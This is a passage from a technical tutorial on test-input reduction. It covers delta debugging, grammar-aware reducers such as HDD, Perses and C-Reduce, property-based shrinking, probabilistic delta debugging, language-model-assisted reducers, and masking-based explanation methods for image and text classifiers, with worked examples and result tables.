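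Delta debugging also needs tests with repeatable outcomes. The 2002 paper gives no ddmin results for two inputs to UNITS, a program that converts measurements, because their outcomes could not be reproduced reliably. The first paper had listed 221,095 tests for one of these inputs.

### dd: finding a difference

The cost of large results led Zeller and Hildebrandt to a second algorithm, dd. It keeps two inputs, one that passes and one that fails, and brings them closer together. The passing input starts out empty and the failing input starts out complete. Call them P and F, and split the units that are in F but not in P into *n* parts. dd applies the first of these rules that fits:

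| What dd finds | What it does | Next *n* |
|---|---|---|
| P plus one part fails | makes this the new F | 2 |
| F minus one part passes | makes this the new P | 2 |
| P plus one part passes | makes this the new P | *n* − 1, at least 2 |
| F minus one part fails | makes this the new F | *n* − 1, at least 2 |
| every outcome is unresolved | splits the difference more finely | 2*n*, up to the number of units |

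dd stops when the parts are single units and every outcome is unresolved, or when only one unit separates P from F. The difference is then 1-minimal in its own sense: adding any one of its units to P no longer gives a pass, and taking any one of them out of F no longer gives a failure.

The calendar program crashes on any entry containing both *call* and *tomorrow*, such as *remind me to call Ana tomorrow*. Given this entry, dd can first test *remind me to*, which passes and becomes P. It then adds *call Ana*, and the result also passes. The passing and failing inputs now differ only by *tomorrow*, so dd stops after two tests, while ddmin takes eight to reach *call tomorrow*. But dd shows only that adding *tomorrow* to *remind me to call Ana* causes a crash. *Call* is just as necessary, and the owner has to find it among the words the two inputs share.

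dd returns a difference that is a contrastive set for the final F, because removing it from F makes the failure disappear. ddmin returns a set that is sufficient for the failure, but it tests this only by deleting the rest of the input.

If no outcome is unresolved, dd needs at most log₂ *N* tests and always ends on a single unit. Its worst case is the same as ddmin's. Zeller and Hildebrandt ran both algorithms on the random inputs with the stricter test:

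| Program | Characters left by ddmin | Tests by ddmin | Difference found by dd (characters) | Tests by dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRTPLOT | 1 | 14–24 | 1 | 12–22 |
| UNITS | 77 | 623–684 | 1 | 15–22 |
| UL (underlines text) | 516 | 2,307–7,138 | 1 | 12–22 |
| NROFF | 9–61 | 141–5,565 | 1–17 | 15–473 |
| TROFF (formats text for typesetting) | 8–393 | 141–43,963 | 1 | 15–24 |
| FLEX | 6,749 | 34,450–37,454 | 1 | 23–51 |

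Unresolved outcomes can make dd run more tests and end with a larger difference. In the NROFF row, dd ran 473 tests on an input of 100,000 characters. Of these, 390 were unresolved, and dd ended with a difference of 17 characters. On the same input, TROFF produced one unresolved outcome, and dd narrowed the difference to a single character in 20 tests.

dd is the better choice when the failure depends on the amount of input rather than on any particular piece of it. The 516 characters that ddmin leaves for UL all look equally important. dd's answer, that 515 characters are fine and one more causes a crash, suggests a limit on length, much as a boundary pair would. It also helps when a tester can't afford thousands of runs. On the GCC program, dd took 59 tests and found a difference of two characters. Changing `i = i + j + 1` to `i + j + 1` stopped the crash, which suggested that GCC was mishandling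 that expression when it substituted it into the next line.

Delta debugging also works well on a program that worked until someone changed it, because the tester already has a passing version and wants to know which change broke it. Zeller lists program changes, program input and user interaction as typical sources of failures. The method started with program changes, and "delta" is the usual symbol for a change. In a March 2025 retrospective on the method's origins, impact and limitations, Zeller and Hildebrandt call program inputs its most popular application.

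### Running ddmin again

The simplest way to shrink a large 1-minimal result is to run ddmin again on its own output. Vince uses a C program to show why this helps. The program computes a sum and a product, and the reducer has to preserve only the printed product. At first, ddmin can't remove the function *add*, because the main program still calls it. By the time ddmin has deleted the call, it is working on single lines, and deleting any one line of *add* makes the program invalid. A second run starts with large pieces again, one of which contains the whole function, so ddmin can delete it at once.

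Vince repeated ddmin until the output stopped changing, using 13 JavaScript files and 18 C programs that had exposed faults in the software that runs or compiles them. The averages compare the final output with that of a single run:

| Units | Inputs | Reduction in size | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| characters | JavaScript files | 68% | 111% |
| lines | all | 48% | 66% |
| lines, then characters | all | 46% | 96% |

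The most extreme line-level case was an 8,141-line C program. One run cut it to 1,407 lines, and further runs cut it to 50 with only 28% more tests. One JavaScript file shrank from 5,201 characters to 2,383 after the first run and to 452 after the fifteenth, but the number of tests rose from 17,391 to 66,097.

Short inputs gained less. With lines as units, eight of the 13 JavaScript files didn't shrink further, and Vince found by examining them by hand that they were already as small as they could get without cutting into lines. Whether the extra runs help also depends on luck, since a piece has to line up with something the program can do without. A reducer that uses the grammar of C can treat the whole of *add* as a single unit from the start.

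## Reducers that use the structure of the input

ddmin ignores where tags, brackets and statements end, so many of the candidates it builds from a program or document are malformed. In *HDD*, Misherghi and Su (2006) ran ddmin on a 433-line XML file that crashed Mozilla. With characters as the units, its record of past results filled 4 GB of memory, and without that record it was still far from finished after a day. With lines as the units, it took 1,092 tests and left 92 lines, including many pairs of tags unrelated to the crash. The result was still 1-minimal, because removing only one tag of a pair makes an XML parser reject the file.

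A reducer wastes fewer tests if it has some information about the input's format. Such reducers differ mainly in how much information they need and who has to supply it.

### Working down the tree

Misherghi and Su's hierarchical delta debugging (HDD) first parses the input into a tree. For a C program, the functions and global variables are at the top, with statements below them and expressions further down. HDD then follows three steps:

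1. Run ddmin with the nodes of the top level as units. Removing a node removes everything beneath it.
2. Delete the nodes that turned out to be unnecessary, and move down one level.
3. Repeat until there are no more levels.

On the C program that Zeller and Hildebrandt had used to crash GCC, HDD removes two of the three functions at the first level. At the second level it removes the remaining function's return type and return statement, and at the third it empties the header of that function's loop. Deleting some nodes, such as the condition of a `while` loop, would make the program invalid C, so HDD replaces them with the smallest legal fragment, for example 0.

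The table gives sizes in tokens, which for a program are its names, numbers and symbols. The last column gives sizes for a version that repeats HDD until a run removes nothing.

| Input | Starting size | ddmin | HDD | HDD, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the GCC program | 277 tokens | 53 after 680 tests | 51 after 86 | 51 after 164 |
| boom7.c | 420 tokens | 102 after 3,727 | 57 after 144 | 19 after 304 |
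| cache.c | 25,011 tokens | 62 after 1,743 | 61 after 191 | 58 after 327 |
| the XML file | 433 lines | 92 after 1,092 (by line) | 8 after 124 | 8 after 167 |

Repeating HDD helped most with boom7.c, which declares many variables and uses them deep inside one expression. HDD reaches the declarations first, while the variables are still used, and doesn't return to them after removing the uses. A second run can then remove the declarations.

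The number of tests HDD needs depends on the shape of the tree. If every node has four children and two of them matter, the number grows at worst in proportion to the size of the input. If only one child of each node matters, it grows with the logarithm of the size. But if the input is a flat list, HDD makes a single call to ddmin, and the worst case is again quadratic. HDD is therefore a good choice for deeply nested data. It is also easy to implement, and Misherghi and Su's XML version took fewer than 150 lines of Python.

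### Trying only grammatical candidates

HDD uses a language's grammar to build the tree, but not to decide what it may delete. Sun, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Perses* that HDD can therefore delete, for example, the name from a variable declaration. Their reducer, Perses, checks the grammar before it changes a node. Where the grammar allows any number of items, such as statements in a block, Perses runs ddmin on the items. If the grammar requires at least one, Perses always keeps one. Perses can sometimes replace a construct with fixed parts, such as an `if` statement, with something inside it that is legal in the same place. It looks for such replacements up to four levels down.

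Suppose the behaviour to preserve is that this program prints "Hello world!":

```
int main() {
  int a = 1;
  if (a) {
    printf("%d\n", a);
    printf("Hello ");
    printf("world!\n");
    printf("End\n");
  }
  return 0;
}
```

Perses always works on the largest remaining node:

1. It replaces the body of `main` with the block inside the `if`. The candidate is grammatical but doesn't compile, because nothing declares `a`.
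2. It tries to delete the three statements in `main`, without success.
3. It replaces the `if` statement with the block inside it, and then the block with the statements it contains. Both changes preserve the output.
4. It runs ddmin on the four print statements and removes the first and last.
5. Nothing uses `a` any more, so it deletes the declaration.

Only the two necessary print statements and `return 0` remain inside `main`. Step 3 is the only step that ddmin and HDD lack, because they cannot delete the `if` and keep its contents unless someone programs a special case.

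Sun and colleagues compared the reducers on 20 large C programs that trigger bugs in GCC and Clang. On average, Perses produced results 2% of the size of those from a line-based delta debugger, in 23% of the time, and 45% of the size of those from HDD, in 47% of the time. C-Reduce, which was written specifically for C and C++, left 167 fewer tokens than Perses on average, but Perses needed only 38–60% of its time.

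Perses is the natural choice for reducing a program in any language that has a grammar. *Meet Perses* lists support for Python, Rust, Go, WebAssembly and several dialects of SQL, among others. *Ad Hoc Syntax-Guided Program Reduction* reports that adding a language used to require converting the grammar to a special form, editing the source code of Perses and rebuilding it. Perses starts with the largest node, and *Pardis* finds that it can spend a lot of time on nodes that should have had a low priority.

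### Rewriting instead of deleting

C-Reduce came out of a backlog much like Mozilla's. In *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, Regehr recalls that he and his colleagues were finding so many compiler bugs by random testing that reducing the programs by hand delayed the reports. He eventually reported around 500 bugs. Delta debugging didn't help enough because it only removes pieces of the original program. Regehr and his colleagues found that its outputs for C were typically too large, or invalid because they relied on undefined behaviour.

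A reducer can't make some simplifications by deletion alone. To drop an unused parameter from a function, it has to change the definition and every call in the same step. C-Reduce therefore consists of many passes, each making one kind of change, such as removing a declaration, expanding a macro or simplifying an expression. Dozens of them use the Clang compiler to rewrite the source code. C-Reduce repeats the passes until none of them makes progress.

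The order of the passes greatly affects speed, because one pass often makes it possible for another to reduce the input further. MacIver advises first running fast passes that shorten the input, and leaving those whose running time grows quadratically until the others stop making progress. He also advises against repeating a pass before some others have run. But he describes current orderings as ad hoc and isn't sure anyone knows how to choose them well.

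Regehr and colleagues report that C-Reduce's outputs were on average more than 25 times smaller than those from their other reducers and from the tool most compiler developers used. The drawback is that someone has to write the passes for each language. *Announcing C-Reduce* calls this dependence on one language "displeasing" but says C and C++ programs can't be fully reduced without it.

### Shrinking the choices behind a generated input

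In property-based testing, the tester writes a property that should hold for every input, and a library generates random inputs to find one that breaks it. The failing inputs tend to be large and messy, so the library also shrinks them. QuickCheck, the Haskell library that made the method popular, does this with a shrinker, a function that takes a value and lists simpler ones. QuickCheck moves to the first simpler value that still breaks the property, and repeats until none does. It supplies shrinkers for common types such as numbers and lists, and testers write the rest.

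A hand-written shrinker can produce values that the generator never would. Suppose the owner of the calendar program generates meetings by drawing a start hour from 0 to 20 and an extra length from 0 to 2. The meeting ends at *start + extra + 1*, so it always ends after it starts. The program crashes on any meeting that starts at 13:00 or later, and the generator produces one from 19 to 22. A shrinker that reduces the start and end hours independently can turn this into a meeting from 13 to 0. The program still crashes, but the owner may well dismiss the report because no real meeting ends before it starts.

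Hypothesis, MacIver's library for Python, shrinks the random choices that produced the meeting instead of editing the meeting directly. It then runs the generator again on a sequence of choices that is shorter or has lower values. In the next table, the generator draws a 1 to add another meeting and a 0 to stop. The table leaves out some failed attempts.

| Choices | Meetings they produce | Crash? | What the reducer does |
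|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 0, 1, 19, 2, 0 | 9–10 and 19–22 | yes | starts here |
| 1, 19, 2, 0 | 19–22 | yes | keeps the deletion |
| 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0–3 | no | puts 19 back |
| 1, 13, 2, 0 | 13–16 | yes | keeps 13 |
| 1, 12, 2, 0 | 12–15 | no | puts 13 back |
| 1, 13, 0, 0 | 13–14 | yes | keeps 0 and stops |

Every meeting in the table ends after it starts, although the reducer has no rule about meetings. The owner doesn't have to write a shrinker. But deleting a choice can change the meaning of all the later ones. Without the 9, the first sequence becomes 1, 0, 1, 19, 2, 0, and the generator reads 19 where it expects a 0 or a 1. The method also needs the choices, so it can't reduce a file that a user sends in.

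Hypothesis prefers shorter sequences and, among sequences of equal length, the one that comes first in dictionary order. MacIver thinks this makes a reducer easier to reason about than QuickCheck's, which has no fixed order. In principle, a fixed order also gives every bug a single best input, which matters for normalisation.

He also considers most of ddmin's optimisations the wrong ones. When little of the input can be removed, ddmin runs up to twice as many tests as the plain loop. His own deletion pass tries deleting single elements at random positions. When a deletion works, the pass uses a binary search to extend it to as much of the surrounding sequence as possible. This gives most of the benefit of large deletions without running tests for them when they are unlikely to work.

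### Giving each unit a probability

HDD and Perses call ddmin on one list of nodes after another, so a faster replacement for ddmin speeds them up as well. *WDD* (2024) describes this as the usual way to apply delta debugging to programs. Probabilistic delta debugging (ProbDD), introduced in 2021, is one such replacement. It gives each unit a probability *p* of being essential, and all units start with the same value. To choose the next group to remove, it sorts the units from least to most likely to be essential, and takes the first *s* of them, where *s* maximises the expected number of units removed:

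gain(s) = s × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₛ)

The product is the probability that none of the *s* units is essential. A larger group removes more if the attempt succeeds, but is less likely to succeed. If the behaviour survives, the group is gone for good. If it disappears, at least one unit in the group must have been essential, and ProbDD raises the probability of each:

new pᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₛ))

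For a group of one, this gives a probability of 1, so ProbDD never tries to remove that unit again. ProbDD stops when every remaining unit has a probability of 1.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* illustrates the method with an eight-line Python program that crashes on its last line:

```
1  import math, sys
2  input = sys.argv[1]
3  a = int(input)
4  b = math.e
5  c = 3
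6  d = pow(b, a)
7  c = math.log(d, b)
8  crash(c)
```

Every line starts at 0.25. Groups of three and four then have the same expected gain, about 1.27, and the example uses four.

| Lines removed | Still crashes? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 8 | no | their probability rises to 0.37 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | yes | these lines are gone |
| 1, 5 | no | rises to 0.61 |
| 4, 8 | no | rises to 0.61 |
| 4 | yes | gone |
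| 5 | no | rises to 1 |
| 1 | yes | gone |
| 8 | no | rises to 1 |

After eight tests, only `c = 3` and `crash(c)` remain. On the same program, ddmin takes 30 tests and removes only line 5, because line 7 also sets `c` and every other line leads up to it. Both results are 1-minimal. ProbDD chooses at random among units with equal probabilities, so its result here was lucky, and another draw could have left more lines.

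On 76 larger inputs, ProbDD took 27% less time than ddmin and ran 52% fewer tests, with no significant difference in the size of the results. It runs fewer tests because it skips two kinds that rarely succeed. On 20 C programs, more than half of ddmin's 901,128 tests kept one small part of the input and removed everything else, and 9 of these succeeded. Another 19% repeated an earlier removal, and 222 of these succeeded. About 5% of the remaining tests succeeded, close to ProbDD's rate of 4.3%.

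ProbDD's probabilities effectively count failed attempts. If all units have the same probability *p*, the gain is *s*(1 − *p*)ˢ, which is largest at *s* = −1/ln(1 − *p*). At that size, (1 − *p*)ˢ equals 1/e, so each failed attempt multiplies *p* by 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58. The group sizes can therefore be calculated in advance. Starting from *p* = 0.1, the value used for the C programs, the groups contain 9 or 10 units, then 6, 3, 2 and 1. Counter-based delta debugging, a simplified algorithm that follows such a schedule, performs as well as ProbDD. Removing the randomness makes no significant difference either.

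Neither algorithm guarantees 1-minimality, because neither goes back to units it has already tried. On the C programs, 76 of 6,871 calls to ProbDD (1.1%) left a unit that could still be deleted on its own. This hardly matters inside a reducer that repeats its passes. Someone who runs ProbDD once on a plain list can guarantee a 1-minimal result by running the one-at-a-time loop afterwards.

### Language models as helpers

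Grammars, passes and generators take human effort, which is hard to justify for a format whose inputs need reducing only once. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reducer. Their system, ReduceFix, gives Qwen-Plus a description of a programming task and one example of a working reducer for another task. The model returns a Python script that runs ddmin on inputs in the new format. The script accepts a reduced input if a faulty program and a correct one give different outputs on it, and has 60 seconds to finish.

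They tested this on 200 faulty C++ programs submitted to 20 programming-contest tasks. The median failing input was larger than 1 MB. The scripts shrank the input in 95% of cases, by 89% on average. When the same model wrote a shorter failing input itself, it succeeded in only 40% of cases. This also cost more, $0.63 in total compared with under $0.02 for the scripts, because the model had to read the long inputs.

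In one failed case, the bug depended on the size of certain identification numbers. The script had renumbered everything from 1, which hid the bug. Yang and colleagues fixed this by running the interestingness test right after the renumbering and undoing it if the bug had disappeared. A script should test every change this way, including changes that look harmless.

ReduceFix is meant to help a second model repair the faulty program. The table shows how many of the 200 programs each model repaired within ten attempts, depending on which failing input its prompt contained.

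| Model | No failing input | Full input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 17 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40 | 38 | 51 |
| Qwen-Plus | 118 | 118 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133 | 126 | 134 |

Including the full failing input in the prompt never increased the number of repairs and usually reduced it. Reduced inputs led to clearly more repairs than full ones, but with the strongest model they gained only one repair over a prompt with no failing input. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding the full input alongside the reduced one brought the total back down to 38 repairs, so a large part of the benefit comes from keeping the prompt short.

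A model can also propose the candidates itself while ordinary software tests them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models*, first reduce the program with Perses, then give the result to a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model analyses the program, describes a change and the reason for it, and submits a candidate. The software runs the interestingness test and keeps the smallest program that has passed, so a wrong guess wastes only one test run. The model may temporarily make the program longer, for instance by unrolling a loop, but after five rounds without a smaller passing program, the software goes back to the smallest version.

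In one example, Perses cut a program that triggers a Clang bug to 109 tokens. The model then identified a redundant condition, which checked whether a variable that always held 165 was nonzero, and merged three global variables into one. The final program had 49 tokens, compared with 68 from C-Reduce, and the merged variable, `t`, appears nowhere in the original. Rewriting gives a developer a smaller program that triggers the same bug, but the result is not a part of the original input, as it would be if the reducer only deleted code.

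Vulcan adds more aggressive changes to Perses, and LPR has a language model apply a fixed list of such changes. The averages below cover 30 C, 20 Rust and 10 JavaScript programs.

| Reducer | Tokens left, C | Tokens left, Rust | Tokens left, JavaScript | Minutes per C program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perses | 254 | 212 | 56 | 27 |
| Vulcan | 195 | 184 | 38 | 157 |
| LPR | 181 | 202 | 41 | 92 |
| C-Reduce | 135 | 201 | 43 | 104 |
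| Zhou and colleagues | 82 | 118 | 23 | 45 |

The new reducer doesn't always produce the smallest result. On one C program it left 148 tokens, while C-Reduce left 78. The result also depends on the software around the model. On the C programs, two general-purpose coding agents left 127 and 153 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues' reducer left 80 with the same model. Their reducer gives the model up to three separate sessions. With one long session, the model stuck to its earlier approaches, and with a new session for every attempt, it kept proposing changes that had already failed.

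The model calls cost about 3.5 cents per program. For another 2 cents, a second agent turns the successful changes into ordinary passes that need no model. It wrote 58 passes from 30 C programs. On 30 new programs, Perses and these passes, without the model, left an average of 159 tokens in about 37 minutes, while C-Reduce left 140 in nearly two hours. With the model, the average fell to 89. So a model can now write much of the code that made C-Reduce hard to build. For Rust, though, the learned passes contributed only 5% of the reduction, perhaps because the programs had less in common.

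### Choosing a reducer

| Input | Reducer to try first | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat list, such as log lines or user actions | ddmin, or the counter-based version if tests are slow | a way to split the input | the counter-based version may not reach 1-minimality |
| nested data, such as XML | HDD, repeated | a parser | little gain if the tree is flat |
| program in most languages | Perses | a grammar | many candidates still don't compile |
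| C or C++ program | C-Reduce | a test that rejects undefined behaviour | slow |
| value from a random generator | Hypothesis | the choices behind the value | can't reduce inputs from elsewhere |
| unusual format with no reducer | script written by a model | a description and an example | may hide the bug by rewriting |
| program still too large after Perses | model that proposes candidates | a few cents per program | results vary between runs |

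## Removing parts of an input to a classifier

Unlike a compiler, a classifier returns a prediction for every candidate, so no test is unresolved. A reducer can also use the confidence score to rank the candidates that pass.

Removing a pixel is harder because a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture, needs a complete grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that such a network can't be given an image with a hole in it. The removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the network responds to the replacements as well as to the pixels that remain.

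### Ways to take out a unit

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of an input. Their removal operators, and plain deletion, fall into a few groups:

- **Delete** the unit and close the gap. This works for words.
- **Zero** it, which in an image usually means painting it black.
- **Use a default value**, such as grey or the unit's average over the training data.
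- **Blur** it, so that only coarse shapes remain.
- **Sample** a replacement from other inputs or from a model that generates plausible content. Many methods average the classifier's output over all possible replacements.

Suppose a classifier takes a strip of five pixels as input, with brightness from 0 (black) to 10 (white). It outputs *lamp* if any pixel is at least 4 brighter than a neighbour. The strip 5 5 9 5 5 shows a lamp in front of a grey wall. The one-at-a-time reducer works from left to right and keeps a change if the output is still *lamp*.

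| Removal operator | Pixels left | Why |
|---|---|---|
| delete | 3 and 5 | the lamp needs a darker neighbour, and deletion moves pixel 5 next to it |
| zero | 5 | a grey pixel is 5 brighter than the black around it |
| average value (5) | 3 | the filling looks like the wall |
| blur (average of the pixel and its neighbours) | 3 and 4 | blurring pixels 2 and 4 spreads the lamp's light to both sides |
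| sample 4, 5 or 6 at random | usually 3 | sometimes both sampled neighbours are 6, which is too bright |

With zeroing, the reducer removes the lamp and keeps a piece of wall. Checking the empty input doesn't reveal the problem, because the strip is then all black and the classifier doesn't label it a lamp without a bright pixel.

None of these operators is right for every purpose. Covert and colleagues note that blurred pixels still depend on the originals, so large smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring. They argue that the only approach consistent with the laws of probability is to average the output over possible replacements, weighting each by its probability given the units that remain. This average is difficult to compute, so most methods approximate it or use something simpler.

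### What black squares do to real classifiers

Jain and colleagues blacked out square patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the altered images. As they blacked out more patches, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories such as *maze*, *crossword puzzle* and *carton*. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the predictions that had changed had little to do with the photograph.

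This also affects explanations from LIME, a popular method that scores regions of an image by switching them on and off. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different filling colours, the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random rankings would. Reducers have the same problem. When the prediction to preserve is *flatworm*, a reducer may keep patches only because they offset the effect of the black squares, and when it is *crossword puzzle*, the prediction may depend mostly on the squares.

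A vision transformer avoids much of this because it treats each patch of the image as a token, so a researcher can drop a patch's token without putting anything in its place. Jain and colleagues found that such a model often gave the same answer even with large parts of the image removed. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also helped, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

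Painting patches black can mislead a vision transformer too. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, the model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but answers *healthy* when irrelevant patches are black and the tumour is still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model gives each label on masked and on clean inputs:

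bias = Σ masked share × ln(masked share / clean share)

The sum is over the labels. If a model classifies 50% of the clean scans and 90% of the masked scans as healthy, the bias is about 0.37. If masking doesn't change these shares, the bias is 0.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that masked inputs get the same labels as the clean originals. The bias depends strongly on how much of the input is masked, so they recommend a separate correction for each level. This matters for reduction because a reducer goes from masking almost nothing to masking almost everything. MCal takes little computation, but a reducer that uses it finds what is sufficient for the corrected model, which may differ from what is sufficient for the original.

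### Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, designed a reducer for classifiers called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). SIS masks parts of an input while keeping the classifier's confidence at or above a threshold. It replaces each masked part with that part's average value from the data. They found that sampled values affected predictions about as much as averages did, while zeros disturbed them more.

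The algorithm has three stages:

1. **Mask everything, least harmful first.** Try masking each remaining unit by itself, and permanently mask the one that leaves the highest confidence. Repeat until no units are left, and record the order.
2. **Rebuild in reverse.** Starting from the fully masked input, restore the last unit masked, then the one before it, and so on until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored units are the first sufficient set.
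3. **Look for another set.** Mask the first set in the original input. If the confidence is still at or above the threshold, repeat the first two stages on the other units. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose SIS uses a threshold of 0.9 on the review *a superb cast and a delightful script*. The classifier's confidence that the review is positive is 0.98 with both adjectives, 0.93 with only *superb*, 0.91 with only *delightful* and 0.62 with neither. The other five words have no effect. SIS masks those five first, then *delightful*, then *superb*. Restoring *superb* brings the confidence to 0.93, so *superb* alone is the first set. With only *superb* masked, the confidence is 0.91, still above the threshold, so SIS runs a second round and finds *delightful*. Masking both lowers the confidence to 0.62, which is below the threshold, so SIS stops.

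Stage 1 has to continue to the end because confidence can recover. In one image of a handwritten 9, the confidence fell below the threshold of 0.7 and rose above it again as SIS masked more pixels. Stopping at the first drop would have left a much larger set.

Each set is 1-minimal, meaning that masking any one of its units takes the score below the threshold. Stage 2 stops at the first set that reaches the threshold, so the next smaller set must fall below it. Stage 1 made that smaller set by masking the least harmful unit, so masking any other single unit would also leave the score below the threshold. Masking several units at once could still keep the score at or above the threshold, so a set is not necessarily subset-minimal.

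Masking all the sets together always brings the confidence below the threshold, unless they include every unit. Their union is therefore a contrastive set, at least for this replacement. But the sets can't share units, so SIS can miss alternatives. If *superb* were sufficient with either *cast* or *script*, SIS would report only one of the pairs, because *superb* would already be masked during the search for the other. If the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, SIS returns no sets.

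### Counting the model calls

For an input of *p* units, stage 1 tries *p* candidates, then *p* − 1, and so on down to 1, which makes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 calls to the model. Stage 2 needs no new calls if the reducer has stored the results. The seven-word review takes 28 calls for the first set and 21 for the second. Images take far more:

| Image | Pixels | Calls for the first set |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 307,720 |
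| small photograph, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 524,800 |
| ImageNet photograph, 299 × 299 | 89,401 | about 4 billion |

SIS ranks all the remaining units before each removal, so it has no quicker best case, unlike ddmin. A graphics processor can run the candidates of one round in parallel. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that a small photograph takes 30 to 60 seconds.

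For ImageNet, they replaced the exhaustive ranking with a gradient, which estimates in one calculation how masking each pixel would change the confidence. They mask 100 pixels at a time, so one photograph needs about 900 gradient calculations. A batch of 32 photographs takes one or two minutes on ten graphics processors. The resulting sets reach the threshold but may be larger than those from the exhaustive ranking.

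The exhaustive method's extra calls produce smaller sets. Carter, Mueller and colleagues compared SIS with methods that score each unit's importance, including LIME. When they kept only as many top-scoring units as SIS had kept, the confidence often fell well below the threshold. When they added units until the confidence reached the threshold, the sets were larger than those from SIS. They also tested the methods on 422 models that predict where particular proteins attach to DNA, a task where biologists already know many of the patterns. The SIS sets matched these patterns more closely than the other methods' sets did.

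Carter, Jain and colleagues used sufficient input subsets (SIS) to study overinterpretation, in which a classifier makes confident predictions from pixels that mean nothing to people. Feng and colleagues had used a similar technique on text.

### Learning a mask

A reducer decides whether each pixel stays or goes. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 instead. For a constant filling, the altered pixel is

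*m* × original + (1 − *m*) × filling

so *m* = 1 keeps the pixel and *m* = 0 replaces it. Because *m* can change gradually, a computer can improve the whole mask at once by following the gradient. There are two versions of the task:

- The **deletion game** minimises λ × Σ(1 − *m*) + the label's score. It looks for a small region whose removal destroys the answer, which resembles a contrastive set.
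- The **preservation game** minimises λ × Σ*m* − the label's score. It looks for a small region that is enough for the answer, which resembles a sufficient set.

The number λ sets how much a larger region has to change the score to be worth including.

Unless it is constrained, the optimisation finds masks that confuse the network without removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Constant colours and random noise produced such artefacts more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts.

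To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shift the image slightly at random so that the mask can't depend on exact positions. They normally blur the masked regions and optimise the mask for 300 rounds. They also simplified the learned masks and applied them to 5,000 images, filling the masked regions with a constant colour, noise or blur. All three fillings quickly lowered the score, which is good evidence that these regions matter whatever replaces them.

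The method takes three hundred rounds, far fewer than SIS's four billion calls, but it needs access to the model's gradients. It produces a smooth map that isn't guaranteed to be minimal, and someone has to choose λ and a cut-off to turn the map into a set of pixels. The smoothness also makes small objects hard to find.

### Delta debugging inside the model

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to units inside an image classifier. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map is a coarse grid that records where in the image the network detected some pattern. In a vision transformer, the units are the patch tokens that enter the last block of layers. DD-CAM removes a unit by setting all its values to zero. A candidate passes if the model's top label stays the same.

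DD-CAM uses a simplified ddmin that tests only complements. In an example with eight units, the label depends on units 2 and 4:

| Active units | Masked in turn | What DD-CAM does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4 changes the label, 5–8 doesn't | drops 5–8 |
| 1–4 | 1 and 2 changes it, 3 and 4 changes it | splits more finely |
| 1–4 | 1 doesn't change it | drops 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 and 3 changes it, 4 changes it | splits more finely |
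| 2, 3, 4 | 2 changes it, 3 doesn't | drops 3 |
| 2, 4 | 2 changes it, 4 changes it | stops |

This takes 11 tests, while the plain loop would take eight, partly because DD-CAM, unlike ddmin, goes back to two parts after each success. As with ddmin, the large cuts save tests only when there are many more units. Each test takes fairly little compute, because only the layers after the masked units have to run again.

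DD-CAM then turns the remaining units into a heatmap. It weights each unit by how much the label's score falls when that unit is removed, sums the weighted units and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The units are 1-minimal, but the highlighted pixels may not be, because a single feature map covers the whole image.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other methods that make heatmaps from a model's internal units, using eight models and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used six measures, such as how far a model's confidence falls when it sees only the highlighted part, and averaged the results within three groups of models, which gave 18 comparisons. DD-CAM was best in 15 of them. Some of its wins were very narrow, such as 0.3120 against 0.3113, and it took roughly 50 to 170 times as long as Grad-CAM, a standard method based on gradients.

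The lead is clearer on chest X-rays. Khadka and colleagues compared the heatmaps for 1,000 X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. Overlap is the area that the highlighted region and the box share, divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the box.

| | DD-CAM | Best other method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
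| overlap | 0.263 | 0.181 | 45% |
| precision | 0.307 | 0.251 | 22% |

Even so, more than two thirds of the area DD-CAM highlights is outside the box. Agreement with radiologists is also an indirect test of an explanation. If a model relies on something a radiologist would ignore, an accurate heatmap should disagree with the box. Khadka and colleagues didn't compare DD-CAM with SIS or learned masks, so the results don't show which kind of reduction works best.

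### Does one pass keep the guarantee?

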